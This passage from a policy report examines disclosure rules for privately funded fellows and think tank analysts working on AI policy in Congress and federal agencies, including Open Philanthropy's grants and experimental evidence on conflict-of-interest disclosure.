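| American Political Science Association, 2010 to 2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

Even these rates may overstate the offices' compliance. Supervisor's reports are due every quarter, so a year-long placement should produce several, but a fellow with a single form counted towards the 42 per cent. On the other hand, AAAS told POGO that its directory was incomplete, and both organisations' fellows may differ from those of smaller sponsors. Filing had improved a little by the latest year, when half of the 26 Senate fellows in the AAAS programme had filed both forms.

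POGO's older numbers need some caution. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, its 2016 study of 2,014 forms going back to 1988, found that about 27 per cent lacked the source of pay and 24 per cent lacked the amount. Two years later, POGO gave 16 and 17 per cent for the same period and did not explain the change. The difference doesn't affect the name-matching, which is the stronger evidence.

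The 2018 study also found that fellows' disclosure forms can leave out a fellowship's sponsors, a gap that would hide Horizon's donors. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies had sent four fellows to Congress with money from sponsors that included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. The fellows' forms correctly named only the institute. Other fellows named AAAS, which had helped to place them, when a different organisation was paying.

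Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit the Senate's records office in person. These findings are eight years old and predate Horizon. They show poor compliance in the decade before its fellows arrived, but not whether the offices that took those fellows filed the forms. POGO's count appears to be the most recent, and the Senate's current guidance still requires the same two forms.

### In a House member's office

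If the same fellow moved to the House, they would not have to file a public report, because the House has no equivalent of Form 41.6. Stretton testified that the House kept no records on fellows. The member's office would know who was paying, because the sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing, but nobody has to publish that confirmation. The fellow also couldn't carry a business card that suggested a job with the House.

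House Rule 24, like the Senate's Rule 38, bars the use of private money for official work. The House rule dates from 1977, when a commission on House administration concluded that a corporation or businessman should not be able to pay for the House's business, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022). A fellowship is exempt if it mainly educates the fellow and gives no "undue advantage to special interest groups."

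The House limit on duties is broader than the Senate's in one respect. According to the House Committee on Ethics' *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), a fellow's work should not bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or to "anyone else with which the individual is affiliated." That could include a former employer with which the fellow still has ties. Members of the 2022 class were arguably also affiliated with Open Philanthropy, since their fellowship carried its name. The link is weaker for later fellows, whom Horizon selected and paid.

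It is unclear whether a policy success counts as a "benefit", just as the meaning of "interest" is unclear in the Senate. The committee illustrates its rule with a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. She may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. This suggests that the committee had commercial gain in mind. On that reading, the example fellow could work on the licensing bill, because Horizon sells nothing that the bill would affect.

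The House cannot technically enforce its rules against someone it doesn't employ, so it holds the member responsible instead. The past cases in the manual concern members who let volunteers or outside advisers do official work, including several complaints against Newt Gingrich in the 1990s. None involves a fellow who advanced a sponsor's cause.

It is also unclear whether a highly paid fellow must file a personal financial disclosure. The House uses the same $151,661 threshold for 2026, but the House Committee on Ethics' *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026) applies it to "officers and employees", and the manual defines an employee as someone the House has appointed. Yet the manual also requires paid fellows to comply with all the laws and rules for House employees. A senior fellow on $190,000 would need to ask the committee. The example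 fellow wouldn't, because $130,000 is below the threshold.

### In a federal agency

At the agency, the fellow could be on an IPA assignment if Horizon qualifies as a lender. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon's training and placement work plausibly fits. The agency and the lender sign an agreement that sets out the job and who pays for it. The agreement would name Horizon but need not identify its donors, and the agency would not normally publish it.

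Agencies have the firmest recusal rule. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch staff to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. It covers people on IPA assignment but not congressional staff. A licensing rule aimed at a handful of AI developers would probably count as a particular matter. A fellow who still owned OpenAI shares would then have to sell them, obtain a waiver or leave the rule to someone else.

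Section 208 covers only financial interests, however. Horizon's interests count because it employs the fellow, but a licensing rule would have no obvious financial effect on it. Open Philanthropy is not the employer, and its wish for safer AI is not a financial interest. Under broader ethics regulations, agency staff should also consider stepping aside when a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, but those regulations mainly concern matters with named parties, such as one company's licence application. An agency could still keep the fellow off the rule as a precaution, but a donor's policy goals would not oblige it to do so under section 208.

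Some agency staff below the public disclosure threshold must file a confidential financial report. Ethics officials can use it to identify conflicts of interest, but the public can't read it.

The public also cannot easily find out how many such fellows there are, because agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. The Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2022 that the personnel office "does not know how often the program is being used across the federal government," according to Axios' *Scoop*.

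### Cruz's letters to four agencies

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to fill that gap in July 2024. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department, and set a deadline of 15 July, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

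President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024, the White House said the agencies had met every deadline so far while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz wanted to know who had done the work, and suspected it was outsiders on IPA assignments.

In his letter to the science foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked for a list of everyone working there under the IPA or similar programmes, with their titles, offices, duties and written agreements. He also asked how many staff the foundation had hired for AI work since October 2023, how many had taken it on alongside other duties, and how many had moved to it full time. The questions were sensible, and the agreements would have been more informative than anything Politico could obtain. But the request was very broad for an inquiry into AI, since the foundation had sought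 funding to help support 1,630 IPA positions and has long borrowed university scientists to run its grant programmes.

Cruz's evidence of improper influence came from the press. He cited Bordelon's article for the charge that fellows served their funders, Thompson's for Schmidt's role in the White House science office, and a March 2024 New York Post story for the claim that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside."

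That conclusion doesn't follow from those reports. Grants from Moskovitz's foundation are not payments by an AI company. Cruz could have cited Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic as a real link to one, but he didn't mention it in the letter. In a footnote, he cited two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he didn't say that either was on an IPA assignment. Only one of the four agencies he wrote to, the Commerce Department, was among those where the Post had reported that Moskovitz's fellows worked.

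Cruz's committee staff had already approached the science foundation and received no response. Axios predicted that a Republican victory in the November 2024 election could turn the letters into a long investigation. The Republicans won the Senate, and Cruz became the committee's chairman. The Washington Examiner returned to the letters in April 2026 and reported no answers from the agencies. Cruz's office did not reply to its request for comment.

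### Ben Buchanan's assignment to the White House

The Examiner learned more about one case from government records it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, now RAND's chief executive, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The documents show that he used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

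Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Cruz had described the IPA as a way for agencies to obtain talent "at no cost", but the Act allows different arrangements, and only the individual agreement shows who ultimately pays. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funding at the time, which made it a major supporter of Buchanan's previous work, but because of the reimbursements it was not covering his White House salary.

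The Examiner's case for a conflict rests on an indirect connection. Moskovitz funded CSET and had invested in Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep the export controls. But the Biden administration had already made the policy by then, and the Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Georgetown, Buchanan's employer, had no obvious financial stake in chip exports that would have required him to step aside under section 208.

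Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule "scrupulously" and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The documents the Examiner described do not contradict him. But the public learned who had paid Buchanan only through a records request, some four years after Matheny left the White House. An agreement between Georgetown and the White House would not have had to mention Open Philanthropy.

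## Would fuller disclosure protect the credibility of AI policy work?

The rules for fellows don't cover most think tank analysts. An analyst can email a legislative proposal to a Senate aide or brief a committee's staff without reporting who paid for the work. The think tank and its donors mostly decide what the public learns about the money.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks

Politico reported two gifts to RAND in spring 2023, $5.5 million in April for work on advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he used the April gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official who also sat on Anthropic's board, had recommended the April gift. That September, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit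 Trust, a five-member body that oversees the company.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million in October 2023 and $2.5 million in 2024. It also gave $6 million for the RAND centre that Jeff Alstott directed. The latest gift, $2.5 million in May 2025, appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The six gifts total $41 million, using Open Philanthropy's figure of $14 million for the biosecurity money rather than Politico's lower figure.

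Georgetown's CSET depended on the foundation far more heavily. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records its starting funding as $55 million over five years. CSET received a reported $42 million more in 2021, though Open Philanthropy lists that grant as $38.92 million. CSET itself announced that an enlarged agreement with "its main funder" had brought its total funding to more than $100 million. Other donors gave much less; the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024), for example, lists $275,000.

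The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, also received several grants for work on advanced AI. One 2020 grant went specifically to the researcher Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing.

RAND, CSET and CNAS all defended their independence to Politico, but on different grounds. RAND cited "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes." CSET went further, claiming "complete and independent discretion over the research projects we conduct" and over its recommendations. CNAS said it "does not take institutional positions on policy issues" and that it accepted money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission.

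RAND's assurance does not cover the choice of subject, which a donor can influence by paying for a training programme and a research fund on emerging technology. CSET's statement covers the choice of projects, but a centre that relies on one donor has an obvious reason to keep that donor interested. At CNAS, positions are those of individual researchers, so a grant for one named researcher matters more than the institution's neutrality.

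### Alstott's proposal and the rules for witnesses

Disclosure can involve authorship as well as money. Alstott asked that both his licensing proposal, which he hoped would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and its "attribution" be kept off the public internet. RAND said the draft was not final. That is a reasonable ground for not posting the text, but it doesn't explain as well why his name had to stay private when about 40 congressional staffers already had the plan.

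The staffers presumably knew the proposal came from Alstott. Politico did not report whether he told them about the $5.5 million RAND received the same month, or whether any of it paid for his work. By June, Matheny was publicly recommending government oversight of AI, so the general position was no secret, and the request for secrecy made ordinary policy advocacy look furtive.

If Alstott had presented the plan at a House hearing, he still would not have had to mention the foundation, because House rules do not require witnesses to disclose private foundation grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), nongovernmental witnesses must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and date from the past 36 months, including money received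 by an organisation they represent. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, two months after the first RAND gift. In a footnote to *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he described RAND's "policy of mandatory disclosure" and its practice of naming who funds its published research, but added that testimony is not a research publication and did not name Open Philanthropy. If he had testified after joining Anthropic's trust, he would probably have had to report that role, but still not the $15.5 million.

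The New Republic noted that the Senate had no comparable rule for witnesses even after the House added the fiduciary requirement in 2021. Alstott testified before the Senate in September 2023. Voluntary disclosure has not filled this gap. Responsible Statecraft (2021) counted 237 think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee and found that under 30 per cent represented institutions that fully disclosed their donors.

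### What reformers want published

David Skaggs, the former congressman who compared Horizon to a front for AIPAC, asked for "full disclosure" of where fellows come from. POGO's Stretton made more detailed proposals in his testimony. He asked the House to require the same reports on fellows as the Senate, and asked both chambers to put the forms online and enforce the rules. He also wanted sponsors to disclose more, and former fellows to be banned for one year from lobbying the office where they had worked.

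In POGO's *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members, the National Taxpayers Union, the Rutherford Institute and three other groups joined POGO in requesting the House reports. They argued that publishing each fellow's source and rate of pay would show voters that Congress was working to earn back their trust.

POGO tried its ideas on its own fellows in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend, length of service and supervising office. Fellows agreed not to work on anything that would directly or indirectly benefit POGO, and POGO limited its conversations with them to pay, personnel and administration. Finalists had to declare their affiliations, which led some to sell assets or step aside from particular work. Stretton called this the "gold standard" and said it had not been an undue burden.

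The standard has gaps when applied to Horizon. POGO's reports followed the Senate form, so a Horizon fellow could meet the standard without mentioning Open Philanthropy. The limits on contact would prevent a sponsor from giving instructions during a placement, but Horizon selects and trains its fellows before the placement starts.

POGO also seems to have read "benefit" narrowly. It campaigns for stronger oversight of government, and its *Announcing First Class of Congressional Oversight Fellows* describes a programme for people who want to learn congressional oversight. Stretton proposed a wider rule for Horizon that would bar work on a funder's policy interests. Under that rule, POGO's fellows could hardly have done the oversight work they came to do.

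### The case for stating a tie first

The main argument that disclosure protects credibility is that nobody can expose a tie an analyst has already stated. During the health care debate of 2009 and 2010, for example, the economist Jonathan Gruber advised Congress while holding government contracts that many lawmakers did not know about. Gruber said no member or staffer had ever asked about them. In the Congressional Record (2010), a senator argued that asking in advance would have let lawmakers question Gruber in person and given him a chance to explain the contracts before he testified.

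CSET and Horizon had the same main funder, Open Philanthropy, and appeared in the same Politico article. CSET had announced its grants, so its spokesperson could confirm that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor and then defend its independence. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's funding came from the foundation, and the article reported his silence. The article still covered CSET, but because CSET had already disclosed its grants, Bordelon had little to reveal about its funding.

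Disclosure also helps people who use the work. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* quotes Representative Jackie Speier on foreign donations to think tanks. She accepted that the money might not distort testimony but wanted it disclosed so that members could judge for themselves. A staffer who knows that a briefing's funder worries about catastrophic risk can ask another expert about bias or privacy. If the briefing is sound, disclosing the funder at the outset also gives the staffer less reason to reject it later because of who paid for it.

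Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out to Politico that TechCongress and AAAS also fund fellows in Congress. They did not argue against disclosure, but their comparison leads to the serious objection that disclosure can hurt the people who comply and spare the rest.

### Who bears the cost of disclosure

In September 2024 Senator Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he asked RAND to identify everyone who had worked on the order and anyone another organisation had paid to work at RAND since January 2021. The second group would have included Horizon fellows. Cruz also asked for a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees in the five months before November 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

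Cruz took part of his evidence from Open Philanthropy's grant pages and Horizon's list of fellows. He wrongly called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, and then linked RAND's AI work to an alleged campaign to censor social media. Public records made these connections easier to draw, but they also let any reader check his claims and see that the foundation's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

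POGO's 2018 investigation shows how disclosure can put those who follow the rules at a disadvantage. It found that the American Nuclear Society had paid $60,000 to a fellow who was working on a Senate energy bill that would probably have benefited the society's members. A national laboratory had paid another fellow $90,868 in similar circumstances. POGO could describe these cases because the Senate had forms for both fellows, and POGO published their names. Fellows whose offices had filed nothing were safer from this scrutiny. Enforcement would remove much of that unfairness, which is a reason to pair online publication with checks for missing forms.

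A rule written only for AI fellows or for one foundation would also be unfair. The U.S. Senate lists fellowships from the Biophysical Society, the energy group ClearPath and the Brookings Institution, among many others, and their sponsors have interests too. Semafor's *Debatable* reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI now also spend directly on politics. A rule covering every sponsor would be fairer and would make a Horizon entry look less like an accusation.

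Junior staff also need some protection. A fellow on a one-year placement has little say over who funds the sponsor and may struggle to answer a senator's accusations. Making the sponsor and the host office responsible for disclosure would help. They know more about the money, and the public could assess the funding without reading a young researcher's biography.

The case of the nuclear society's fellow also shows the risk that disclosure will replace recusal. The form recorded the payment, but the fellow still worked on the bill. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observed that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. One reason may be that disclosure lets everyone continue as before.

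### Experiments on disclosure

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people can correct for a conflict of interest once they know about it. The best-known study is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005). Cain gives the full results in a dissertation of the same name.

In the study, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about that conflict of interest.

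| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
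| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate, or may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Estimators did move further from the advice, but not far enough to offset the increase.

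With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were less accurate because they were more scattered. The increase in error was statistically significant, while the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052). Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value.

A second experiment dealt with some of these problems. Cain and his colleagues had 261 people advise on or estimate the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, in pairs that stayed together for four rounds. Advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. Those paid for high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, although none of the houses had sold for much more than $200,000. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly. Even so, *When Sunlight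 Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) concluded that disclosure could hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

Vague warnings may have very little effect. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, and others read a general notice that the source might be trying to influence them. Neither warning significantly reduced the suggested figure's influence on their estimates.

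Other researchers have found disclosure more helpful. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review a study by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and estimators learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found a similar benefit when investors could punish bad advisers, as did Sah when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically easy to spot. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection applies well to AI policy, where an honest analyst can overrate a risk for years and nobody can prove it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and let advisers build reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when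 advisers compete for clients.

None of these experiments closely matches a Senate office. A Horizon fellow earns the same salary whether or not a licensing bill passes, and so has less incentive to exaggerate. The experiments also included no reporters or rival experts who could follow up on a disclosure. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a staffer to discount biased advice than against publishing the funding.

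Cain cites research by Mercer in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. That supports disclosing a tie up front, but if candour makes an adviser more persuasive, people may rely more heavily on advice that is still biased. Cain and Banker also describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow conflicted advice after a disclosure, because refusing would signal distrust. The pressure eased when they could decline privately. A written statement sent before a meeting should therefore work better than a disclosure made in person.

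### Two model disclosures

A useful disclosure would tell the reader what the funder wants as well as its name, since a bare name gives a busy staffer no idea which way to correct. An imaginary fellow who joined a senator's office in September 2023 could have published this:

- Sponsor: Horizon, which pays me $105,000 a year. (The Senate already requires this information. POGO's proposals would extend the requirement to the House and put the forms online.)
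- Original funder: Good Ventures, which gave 99 per cent of Horizon's 2022 contributions. Its founders want policy to address catastrophic AI risks, and one of them has invested in Anthropic. (This answers Skaggs's call for full disclosure.)
- Host office and dates: the senator's personal office, September 2023 to August 2024. (POGO published the same details for its own fellows.)
- Matters avoided: bills that would license or impose costs on Anthropic and its competitors. (This follows Stretton's limit on work from which a backer could profit, and POGO's no-benefit agreement.)
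- Contact with sponsor: pay and administration only. (This is POGO's contact policy.)

An analyst has no host office, so the equivalent line would say who received the work. An imaginary RAND analyst circulating a licensing plan in May 2023 could have put this on the first page:

- Sponsor: RAND employs me. This draft is my own work and not a RAND report. (This keeps Alstott's caveat but puts the author's name on the document.)
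- Original funder: Open Philanthropy, which wants policy to address catastrophic AI risks, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. None of it paid for this draft. (This answers Skaggs and covers the private money that the House witness rule leaves out.)
- Recipients and dates: 40 congressional staffers from both parties, May 2023. (This extends POGO's practice of naming the host office and length of service.)
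- Matters avoided: advice on contracts or enforcement decisions involving Anthropic. (This applies a narrower version of Stretton's limit to analysts, whom his proposal did not cover.)

Donor-advised funds would make it harder to complete the funder line for Horizon's later years. A sponsor that knows the donor but has promised anonymity could state the share of its budget that came from unnamed donors and whether any of them held a large stake in an AI company. If the sponsor doesn't know who the donor is, it could say so.
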